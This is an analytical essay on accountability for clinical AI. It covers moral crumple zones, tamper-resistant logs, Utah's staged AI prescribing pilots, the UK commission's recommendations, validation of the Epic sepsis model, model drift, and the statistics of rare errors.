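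Many philosophers hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they had control over it and sufficiently understood the action and its likely consequences. People who lack either through recklessness or negligence are not excused. Habli and colleagues apply these conditions to AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London. It reads 48 items from the record of a patient with sepsis and, for each four-hour period, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. When Habli and colleagues wrote, its developers had tested it only on past records.

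A doctor using this system would make the final decision, but she couldn't change how the software reached its recommendation or be sure that the recommendation reflected her aims. Some fluid losses never enter the electronic record, so the software might recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already. The software also doesn't use the patient's earlier states, so it could suggest a sudden change of dose that most doctors would avoid.

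Habli and colleagues say this leaves the doctor with a dilemma. She can work out the treatment herself, in which case the software adds little, or accept advice she can't check. The dilemma is less stark for some errors, because a doctor can see that a patient is overloaded with fluid without redoing the whole calculation. Only experiments can show how often clinicians catch such errors. A slightly wrong dose that produces no signs at the bedside is much harder to catch.

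A sceptic could cite London's examples of treatments that nobody could explain, since doctors still answer for how they use them. This is a good point, because doctors most need to understand the likely consequences of a treatment, and trials can show those. With software, they need to know how often it errs and for which patients. Lawton and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a diabetes system without knowing that it is less accurate for some ethnic groups. The developer and the hospital are in a better position than she is to discover this, and they could tell her.

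Elish calls the likely result a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected its own readings and stopped announcing a stall. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' errors. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

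The way regulators certify autopilots has made it easier to blame the crew. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covered the autopilot and pilot working together, so when they failed together, only the pilot could be at fault. Testing a sepsis score only on stored records leaves the same gap. If a nurse misses one real alert among dozens of false ones, the score has performed as the tests predicted, so the mistake looks like hers.

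Elish relies on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, mostly in the United States. She isn't against automation, and acknowledges that it has made flying much safer. Her cases are good evidence that blame can land on people with limited control, but they don't measure whether misplaced blame leads to more accidents. The argument that it does depends on incentives, since the manufacturer has less reason to hurry with the new sensors if everyone blames the pilots.

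Lawton and colleagues apply the idea to English law. They warn that doctors may become "liability sinks" for AI, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. A patient who sues the developer has to prove that opaque software was defective, which is difficult and expensive. Suing the doctor takes less evidence, and the patient can expect to be paid because the doctor's employer is liable for her negligence. But the court must first find the doctor at fault. Lawton is head of clinical AI at an NHS trust and lists himself as "a potential liability sink" in the paper's declaration of interests.

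Developers also have a commercial reason to keep a doctor nominally in charge. Lawton and colleagues say that software sold as clinical support gets to market more cheaply and quickly than software sold as diagnostic. A company can therefore save money by including a human decision-maker who bears much of the legal risk. The paper describes a danger but doesn't document a series of court cases in which this has happened.

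One remedy is to make each party responsible for the part of the risk it controls. Developers would be responsible for the training data and for telling buyers about known weaknesses, hospitals for thresholds and staffing, and doctors for what they can see and judge at the bedside. Another remedy is to give the doctor more control. Lawton and colleagues suggest software that predicts what each treatment would do, such as its effect on the risk of a heart attack, and leaves the choice to the doctor and patient.

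Habli and colleagues think that none of the people involved, including developers and safety engineers, fully meets the traditional conditions for responsibility. This is a serious problem for deciding whom to blame after an injury, but less serious for duties that a hospital assigns in advance, because the hospital can supply the control and knowledge those conditions require. For example, a safety officer who receives the monthly error counts and has the authority to switch the system off has enough knowledge and control to answer for how she uses them.

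### Trust and tamper-resistant logs

Clearer accountability might also persuade clinicians to use good systems. *Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of 265 American clinicians in which a lack of accountability was a significant obstacle to adopting AI, because clinicians didn't want to take responsibility for faulty software. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 professionals for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*. The professionals' trust depended on clear accountability as well as on local validation, transparency and their institution's endorsement.

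If a system would prevent injuries, getting clinicians to use it improves safety. But the reassurance that accountability gives clinicians would also help a bad system into use, so this argument works only for software that has already passed good tests. Some clinicians may also want accountability mainly for other people. A British GP quoted in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI to Support* said he would feel comfortable only if the technology company took liability for its mistakes. These findings also don't show that accountability is the main barrier to adoption, because they don't compare it with others, such as cost.

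One proposed remedy is a tamper-resistant log, a record in which any alteration leaves a trace. In a common design, each entry includes a code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, the codes no longer match. Pissarra and Souza (2026), in *Generated Context versus Governed State*, want a permanent log of this kind for the patient information that language models use. Corrections would be new entries linked to the old ones. Each entry would carry four times: when the event happened, when someone documented it, when the system received it and when the system first took it into account. If news of a January event arrived in February, an investigator could see that the software didn't have that information in January. Pissarra and Souza work for a company that builds such systems, and they report no empirical results.

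A good log can show what the software recommended, which version was running and whether the doctor overrode it. It stops a hospital or company from quietly rewriting the record after an injury, and it lets investigators look for the same error in other patients. It would also help an injured patient get an explanation.

But a log doesn't prevent the first injury, and it can't show whether a recommendation was right. It will omit the patient's fluid overload if nobody entered it, and there is no guarantee that anyone will read it. A badly designed log could even worsen the moral crumple zone. If it records every click the doctor makes but leaves out the meeting at which managers raised the alert threshold, the doctor's conduct will be the easiest to examine and to blame. The log should therefore also cover decisions about thresholds, updates and staffing.

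### Whether monitoring is only more validation

The best reply to the case for accountability structures is that the useful part of accountability is just more validation. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that one good result never settles how well a model works, and *From bedside to bench* agrees that no tool is ever fully validated. If validation never ends, it includes monitoring, so someone who thinks performance validation is enough can accept everything said so far about watching for faults.

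Youssef and colleagues give the most developed version of this view. They want each hospital to test a system on its own patients before using it, first on historical records and then silently. Hospitals would repeat the tests for as long as the system was in use, and adjust or retrain the model when performance fell. These tests would measure how local staff respond to the software, so they would cover many of the problems in how nurses respond to alerts. Some of the tools for this already exist. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* mentions Assess-AI, an American College of Radiology programme for monitoring how imaging software performs in practice.

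Monitoring is a form of validation, so advocates of the performance view can count it as part of their approach. But a test result doesn't oblige anyone to act. Youssef and colleagues say what should happen when a model drifts, but not who must make it happen or what follows if they don't. The hospital with the unread monthly report was carrying out recurring local validation, even though nobody read the report.

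A supporter could try to close this gap with engineering. *Immunotherapy*, a review of cancer treatment, recommends setting procedures in advance for deciding when to recalibrate, retrain, revalidate or suspend a model. A hospital could go further and program the software to switch itself off when its sensitivity fell below a limit. That would protect patients even if nobody was ever blamed, so a well-designed cut-off could provide some of the safety that people credit to accountability.

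Such a cut-off still depends on people to choose the limit, confirm which patients really had sepsis so that sensitivity can be measured, and arrange other care when the score is switched off. After a few false shutdowns, managers might lower the limit to keep the system running. If nobody has to justify that decision, the protection can disappear without any change in the software. A duty to make these decisions well would itself be an accountability structure, even if it were counted as part of validation.

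### A version that could fail a test

Critics also complain that "accountability" is too vague to make anyone safer and mostly produces paperwork. Some evidence supports them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI in health care and found that researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely evaluated them. A hospital can adopt a policy, appoint a committee and collect signatures without correcting any fault sooner, and the staff who fill in the forms have less time for patients.

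To avoid this, a structure has to specify who acts, on what signal, within what time and with what sanction. For the sepsis score, a hospital might write down something like this (the details are invented):

| Who acts | Signal | Action and time limit | Sanction for failing to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety officer | Monthly sensitivity below 70% | Fix the fault or switch the score off within 7 days | The board reviews her conduct and can replace her |
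| Developer | A hospital reports a serious injury | Investigate and warn other customers within 14 days | Hospitals withhold payment, and the regulator can suspend sales |
| Ward doctor | An alert for her patient | Assess the patient and record a decision within an hour | Her department reviews the case |

The signal that triggers a sanction needs to be designed as carefully as the sanction itself. If a rule flags any month in which measured sensitivity falls below 70%, a hospital with 50 sepsis patients a month and a true sensitivity of 80% would get a false alarm in about 3% of months, or roughly once every three years. If true sensitivity fell to 60%, the rule would catch the fall in the first month about 90% of the time. In a hospital with only 10 sepsis patients a month, the rule would give a false alarm in about 12% of months and would catch the same fall in the first month only about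 62% of the time. The smaller hospital would do better to combine several months of data or pool its cases with other hospitals, although it would then find some faults later.

Time limits involve a similar trade-off. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, accepts periodic checks, at least once a year, for tools whose faults wouldn't immediately endanger patients or whose performance is hard to track in real time. It warns that the wait between checks delays correction. A fault in the sepsis score that began just after an annual check could cause 120 extra missed cases before the next check.

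Sanctions can backfire, because people who expect punishment for mistakes have a reason to hide them. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians involved in patient safety incidents can suffer depression and post-traumatic stress even when the fault lies with the organisation. The sanctions in the table therefore apply to failing to act on a signal. A doctor who makes an honest mistake and reports it would not be sanctioned, and a developer that finds a fault and warns its customers would keep its contracts.

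Hospitals could test such a structure without waiting for rare injuries. An outside team could insert a false drop in sensitivity into the monthly report, without changing the working system or patients' care, and measure how long the safety officer takes to respond. Researchers could compare hospitals that have rules like those in the table with hospitals that have only a general policy. A fast response wouldn't prove that fewer patients come to harm, but if the false figure went unnoticed for months, the structure would not be protecting patients from a real drop in sensitivity.

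## The case for widening permission in stages

Staged authorisation widens a system's permitted use step by step, according to its measured performance. A regulator, or another body that has to answer for its choices, decides what counts as evidence, sets the pass mark and can take permission away.

Widening permission in stages gives each side part of what it wants. Some patients can benefit without waiting years for a large trial, and a bad result stops the system from advancing. Stages also ease a practical problem. The best evidence about a system comes from using it with patients, but it's hard to justify using it with many patients before that evidence exists.

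### One cycle, step by step

The American state of Utah is trying this approach. In October 2026 it allowed an app from a company called Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor writing the prescription. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describe how the pilot works:

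1. The app may prescribe only eight acne medicines, all of which go on the skin. It chooses one after scoring photographs of the patient's face and reading the medical history that the patient enters.
2. For the first 100 patients, physicians check every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
3. To advance, the app's prescriptions must match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time. It must also never miss a "hard stop", which is a reason to refuse the drug or send the patient straight to a physician. The state then has to approve the move.
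4. For the next 400 patients, the app sends prescriptions to the pharmacy itself, and a physician reviews them all every week.
5. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month.
6. The state can end the pilot at any time and for any reason, according to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The ordinary rules then apply again.

The numbers in steps 3 and 5 determine how much protection patients get. Suppose each of the first 100 patients receives one prescription. An app with a long-run physician agreement rate of 90% has about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements out of 100. An app with a long-run rate of exactly 95% has about a 38% chance of falling short.

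Monthly spot checks find common faults well but often miss rare ones. If the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and five were seriously wrong, a random 10% sample would miss all five in about 59% of months. That may be tolerable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would be much more worrying for blood thinners.

Under the state's rule, a pilot's progress depends on published figures and stops if it misses a benchmark, but officials use their judgement to decide whether to end the pilot. A rule that automatically returned a system to full review after poor spot checks would be more predictable and harder for a reluctant official to delay.

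### Utah's first pilot

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try, for a limited time and under supervision, products that existing rules would block. The Office's first clinical agreement was with Doctronic, whose chatbot answers the public's health questions. The Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed in October 2025, lets the company's AI renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start a drug or change a dose. Patients could use the service by January 2026.

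Normally, only licensed professionals can authorise a renewal. The state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed that for 12 months it would not take action against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, as long as the company kept to the agreement. The Division also relaxed some telehealth rules. Privacy law and federal law still apply, and an injured patient can still sue the company.

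A patient proves who they are, uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts records of what pharmacies have dispensed, then recommends renewal or passes the case to a physician. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

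The approved list has about 190 drugs. It excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The last exclusion does not remove every drug for which blood tests matter. The list includes the diabetes drug metformin, and the memorandum notes that a blood test of kidney function is relevant to anyone taking it. The Office also proposed requiring a recent blood test for patients renewing chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list.

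Under the original plan, physicians would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would check every renewal after it reached the pharmacy, and then they would check 5–10% of renewals each month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since tightened the first step, so that physicians have to review 250 renewals for each group of drugs before that group moves to the second step. This is an improvement because, under the original plan, if blood thinners made up 2% of requests, physicians might have reviewed only about five of those renewals before all the drugs moved to the second step. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, physicians now have to review 2,250 renewals in total at the first step.

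The agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but it doesn't set a threshold that the software must meet, as Nolla's later pilot does.

Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the software's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The company's two founders co-wrote the study. It tested how the software handled new complaints, which is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription. Under London's rule that validation covers only the use tested, the study would be weak evidence for renewals, and that would be a good reason to begin with a physician checking all of them.

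### The medical board's request

Utah's medical licensing board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned about the pilot after it had gone live. Doctronic's proposal had promised to share results with the board and presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn. In a letter dated 20 April and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The signatories argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical decision about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They warned that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

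The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They also complained that the board had not acted through a public meeting.

The officials had a fair point about the risk at that moment. As long as a physician carefully checks each renewal first, the patient gets roughly the protection the board wanted. But the board's objection applies fully to the later phases, when the drug could reach the patient before any physician has looked at the case. A refusal based on phase one therefore doesn't settle whether phase two should begin.

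The pilot changed after the letter. The Office and the board set up a joint working group. In May, the Office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and adding checks for riskier medicines. For example, patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a physician at about 90 days. Flecainide has since come off the list, along with butalbital, an ingredient in some headache tablets.

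### Five months of results

The state published the first five months of data in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main percentages. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a physician, who judged that 69% of those referrals were appropriate. For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

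| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 66 | 6 | 72 |
| Software referred the case to a physician | 19 | 9 | 28 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The two kinds of disagreement have different consequences. In the six cases in the top row, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before renewing. In the nine below, the physician thought the software had been too cautious, which wasted some of the physician's time and may have delayed the patient's medicine. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would reduce the number of cases in the bottom row, but it could increase the number in the top row. State officials said they were in no hurry for the software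 to become less cautious.

A more flattering figure includes the opinion of a second physician, who reviewed the recommended renewals that the first did not approve. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. This method can only raise the score, because the second physician did not review the approvals. A second opinion on those might have turned up some that a careful colleague would have refused.

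The choice of figure could decide whether a system advances. Doctronic would fail Nolla's 95% rule on the first physician's verdict but pass it on the combined one.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the board, adds that physicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. That would be a reasonable standard, since no software can agree with every doctor when doctors disagree. Checking the claim would require two physicians to judge the same cases independently, including cases the first one approved. Fierce Healthcare points out that the reviewers so far worked for Doctronic and that the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

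### Agreement and patient outcomes

Even perfect agreement between the software and the physicians wouldn't show that patients were safe. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the software had collected, so anything missing from it could mislead both. Suppose 20 people ask to renew a blood pressure drug, and their kidneys have got worse since the last prescription, but the only sign is a blood test in another clinic's records. If the software recommends renewal for all 20 and the physician agrees each time, agreement is 100% even though the dose may now harm them.

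A simpler example, from a source quoted in Drug Topics (2026), is that a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, but Doctronic's software can't.

Measuring agreement with physicians can also make the software look worse than it is. If the software recommends renewing a prescription and the physician waits for a test first, that counts as a disagreement. But the patient might run out of tablets during the wait, and in some cases renewing would have been safer. Judging which decision was better requires tracking the patient's later health.

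After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in cases where its software and physicians disagreed as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the Office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Physicians were approving every renewal during this period, so these results are weak evidence of how safe the software would be without them. Doctronic also has to report only the harms it becomes aware of, and a patient who faints at home two months after a renewal may never connect the two.

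There is even less evidence of benefit. The Office had only anecdotes at that stage, such as accounts of help in several languages and at any hour, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Its memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but he includes patients who can't afford the drug, and a faster renewal wouldn't help them.

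A trial could measure the benefit directly by randomly offering eligible patients either the AI service or the usual route, then comparing how many days they went without medicine and how often they needed hospital care. The pilot has no comparison group. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that people who choose to use the service may differ from those who don't, so good results among users could partly reflect those differences.

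### More companies and wider tasks

Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in phase one. Its agreement ran until October 2026, and it needed a new decision from the Office to continue after that. Meanwhile, the state had approved several other companies. Legion Health and August AI also renew existing prescriptions. Expect Fitness uses AI to draft pelvic-floor exercise plans, which physical therapists review at first. Nolla's app goes further than the renewal services because it can start a treatment.

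In October, Utah also signed agreements letting two large hospital groups, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, test AI tools and report their findings. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), an Intermountain executive said that up to 40% of today's providers will have retired by 2035, and that the systems for training new ones haven't kept up. If that forecast is roughly right, the alternative to an AI renewal will sometimes be a long wait, which strengthens the case for permitting some uses of AI.

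Utah's procedures have improved over time. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that the October programme uses outside evaluators. Nolla was the first company to meet the medical board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions. Officials seem to have learned from the April dispute, although patients got these protections only after the board protested.

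### Licensing software, and Mello's objections

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants a more permanent system than a series of pilots, in which AI tools would be licensed somewhat as doctors are. According to TechTarget, he argued in the journal *Health Affairs* that these tools increasingly work like human clinicians and should have to meet common standards for deciding when a tool is ready for clinical use. He points out that medicine standardised its training to protect patients from unproven practitioners.

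Utah is considering a similar model as one of its long-term options. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency" (named after the supervised years that follow medical school), and the licensing division would then enforce the rules. Compared with Epstein's list of permitted language models, this kind of licence adds supervised practice and a disciplinary body.

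The comparison with doctors has limits. A medical examination samples a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and examiners can rely on that sample because human skills tend to go together. Software can answer hard questions well and still fail at something easy, so a pass is weaker evidence about tasks that the examination left out. Unlike a doctor, software can also be replaced in an afternoon, when the company changes the model behind the product. A fault in licensed software could affect every patient who uses it, whereas a bad doctor harms only her own patients. A workable licence would therefore have to cover a particular version and a list of tasks, and the company would have to bear any penalty.

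Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford University, raised two objections to the Utah pilot in *JAMA Health Forum*, according to TechTarget's summary. She found the contract unclear about how far Doctronic would be accountable if its prescribing errors injured patients. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah now lists her among its advisers on healthcare AI.

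Doctronic's terms of service strongly supported her first objection. The company told users that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the Office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. The state now says that companies in its pilots can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Before enrolling anyone, they must also have malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. If a company insures itself, an injured patient's compensation depends on the company having enough money to pay the claim.

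The position of the physician named on the prescription is still confusing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls this person "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and says licensing standards for such professionals are untouched. But in the signed agreement, the Division promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician who only lends her name to the software's renewals and never deals with the patient. A patient could still sue her, but the licensing body has given up one of the main consequences that normally make a doctor accountable. This matters most in the later phases, when no physician checks the renewal first.

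The Utah agreements guard against scope creep better when Doctronic adds a task or drug than when it changes its existing software. Doctronic can't add a new task or a new drug without written permission. But it is also expected to update its software regularly, and the agreement doesn't require an updated version to go back to full review. If Doctronic retunes its system to approve more requests, the first 250 renewals will be evidence about a version it no longer uses. A sensible rule would require physicians to review a new batch of renewals after any change that could affect which patients get one.

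Permission can also widen from one company to the next. In April, officials reassured the board that Doctronic's AI could never start a new prescription. Six months later, Nolla's AI could start prescriptions for acne creams. That decision is defensible because acne creams are safer than many of the drugs that Doctronic renews. But it needs its own evidence, since success at renewing a doctor's prescription is weak evidence that software can diagnose acne.

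### Learner plates in the United Kingdom

Each of Utah's agreements covers one company for a limited time. The United Kingdom is considering stages for its national system. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its advice to the government on 10 September. Its brief included accountability, clinical practice and how healthcare organisations govern themselves, as well as the safety and effectiveness of devices.

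The Commission made 44 recommendations, including continuous monitoring, shared responsibility, stronger enforcement and supervised early use. It likens supervised early use to the learner plates that new drivers display while an experienced driver sits beside them. The comparison is helpful because a learner has to pass a test to drive alone, and the authorities can take a licence away later. An important difference is that each kind of clinical AI would need its own test, whereas the driving test is the same for everyone.

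The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October. This is a promise to act, but it does not itself give manufacturers or hospitals new duties. Those duties will exist only when Parliament, regulators or the health service write them into law, device rules or contracts. "Shared responsibility" in particular will remain unclear until someone specifies who is responsible for what. Utah is further ahead in this narrow sense because its agreements already bind the companies that signed them, although they cover far fewer patients.

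### Who sets the threshold

People who trust performance data and those who want accountability can both accept a supervised start, because it produces the data and makes specific people responsible for acting on it. They can still disagree about when supervision should end.

In Utah, much of that disagreement is about what to compare the software with. The medical board compares it with a physician who reassesses the patient at each renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compares it with current practice, in which busy clinics often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and a pharmacist can sometimes issue an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. Software could easily do better than current practice and still fall short of a physician who reassesses the patient each time.

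The two standards led to different answers on medical records. Critics wanted Doctronic to see a patient's full record before any renewal. The Office replied that about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary-care provider, and that such a rule might shut out the people who most need the service. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note the reasons of those who decline. It conceded that missing records matter most in long-term treatment. The Office based its position partly on the fact that a physician was checking every renewal, so this decision, like the refusal to suspend the pilot, needs review before phase two.

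Better data would help in deciding whether to drop the full-record rule, but wouldn't always settle the question. If a trial showed that dropping the rule leads to, say, three more drug injuries and ten fewer strokes per 100,000 patients, most people would drop it. If it led to ten more injuries and three fewer strokes, most would keep it. For results in between, the data wouldn't be enough, because somebody would still have to decide how much a drug injury counts against a stroke.

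Who decides therefore matters a great deal. The Office has a legal duty both to protect the public and to foster innovation, and a company that pays for the reviews saves money when they stop. Both facts are reasons to set the pass mark before the results come in and to use reviewers the company doesn't employ, though neither shows that anyone has acted badly. The Office does answer to the legislature, since it must report to it every year. Legislators could ask it to explain each decision to reduce supervision, including what evidence it rejected.

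Nolla's pilot meets some of these conditions. It has a published pass mark, and the board chooses the physician who oversees the reviews. But the pass mark is based on agreement with doctors, so the app could reach the final stage without anyone having shown that its patients' acne improved.

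## What a validation result shows about harm to patients

A system can score well in a validation study and still harm patients. Its accuracy may drop on a different ward or in a later year, the study may be too small to catch a rare but serious failure, or the software may predict something other than illness. Its predictions can also change how doctors treat people, sometimes for the worse, and an alert can be correct but give staff nothing useful to do. Supporters of the performance view usually propose a better measurement for each of these problems, which is enough to solve some of them.

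### The same software on a different ward

The positive predictive value of an alert depends on the software's sensitivity and specificity and on prevalence, which is the share of patients who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a hospital tests a system in intensive care, where 20% of patients have the condition, and then installs it on a general ward, where 2% do. Sensitivity and specificity are both 90% in both places. For every 1,000 patients, the results are:

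| | Intensive care (20% ill) | General ward (2% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| True alerts | 180 | 18 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 16% |

The software works as it did before, but on the ward about five alerts in six are false. Nurses there may reasonably start to ignore them. To make ward alerts as trustworthy as those in intensive care, the developer would have to raise specificity from 90% to about 99.2%.

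A hospital that knows its own prevalence can do this calculation before it buys anything. But the result will only be right if sensitivity and specificity are the same there as in the validation study, and often they aren't. A specialist hospital, for example, may see advanced cases that are easy to detect, or patients whose many other illnesses make it hard to tell who has the condition.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

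*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis score on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the score. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The score's AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's own figures. It raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a patient with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis.

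Doctors were already treating many of the sepsis cases that the score did catch. Wong and colleagues found only 183 patients with sepsis whom the score flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. The score raised alerts in 6,971 stays, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of these.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The study also covered just one hospital system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests of the model's first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could not have told from Michigan's result how well the score would work on its own patients.

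The second version of the sepsis model is clearly better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared both versions on the same patients in four health systems, and the new one did better at every site and every threshold. With thresholds set so that each version would catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

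The alert score needed to catch 60% of cases still differed widely between sites, even though each had tuned the new version to its own patients. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

Prevalence alone would also have been a poor guide to which hospital's alerts would be more reliable. Sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the analyzed stays at MetroHealth in Cleveland, and 20% of flagged patients had it. Sepsis was more than twice as common in Michigan, at 4.1%, but only 13% of flagged patients had it, because specificity was 83% there and 96% in Cleveland. The researchers think the software is better at spotting sepsis that began before the patient came to hospital, and that Michigan's more complicated patients were harder to classify.

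The figures also depend on how researchers count. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and the percentages above count a patient as caught if any score before the onset of sepsis crossed the threshold. But a nurse looking at an alert wants to know whether the patient will develop sepsis soon, and sepsis followed within 12 hours of only 3% to 5% of high scores.

On Epic's advice, they also ignored scores from the first hour unless a blood count was available, which excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the software's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of how well the score works when its inputs are available, but a hospital has to care for those patients too. *Translating machine learning innovations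 into clinical practice* makes the general point that tests on stored records can't show whether the data a model needs will be available at the bedside.

Better measurement can fix most of this. A hospital can run the score silently on its own patients, choose its own threshold and count every case. It would then know how many alerts to expect, but not whether those alerts save lives. The four-site study was not designed to find that out.

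### Drift

Conditions can also change within the hospital where a model is already in use. Even a change in how staff code diagnoses can cause drift, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*. Models built before the COVID-19 pandemic performed unpredictably once it began.

Drift can cause harm even when medicine is improving. Suppose developers built a model to predict the risk of dying after an operation at a time when 10% of patients died. Better anaesthesia and aftercare then cut deaths to 5%, but the model still predicts 10% on average. Its AUC may not change, but surgeons who rely on its predictions may turn away people who would probably have survived.

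One remedy is to keep measuring the model's performance. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* describes a validation result as a snapshot and suggests prequential testing, in which the hospital checks each prediction against the outcome as soon as it is known. *SMART*, a proposal for documenting clinical AI, includes an example monitoring plan. Staff review the model's calibration and its AUC in different patient groups every three months, and they must revalidate the model if the AUC falls below 0.72 or prevalence shifts by more than 10%.

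The AUC limit in that plan would have missed the problem at the London screening sites, where the software's AUC had not fallen but it flagged more than twice as many women for recall as the human readers did. The quarterly calibration check would have been more likely to catch it. Monitoring is also slow when outcomes take a long time to appear. A sepsis score can be checked against outcomes within days, but it can take years to learn that a mammogram reader missed a cancer.

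### Errors too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a developer tests a system on 3,000 cases and finds no severe errors. The true rate could still be well above zero. If each case has a probability p of a severe error, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, statisticians commonly set that chance to 5%:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
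2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

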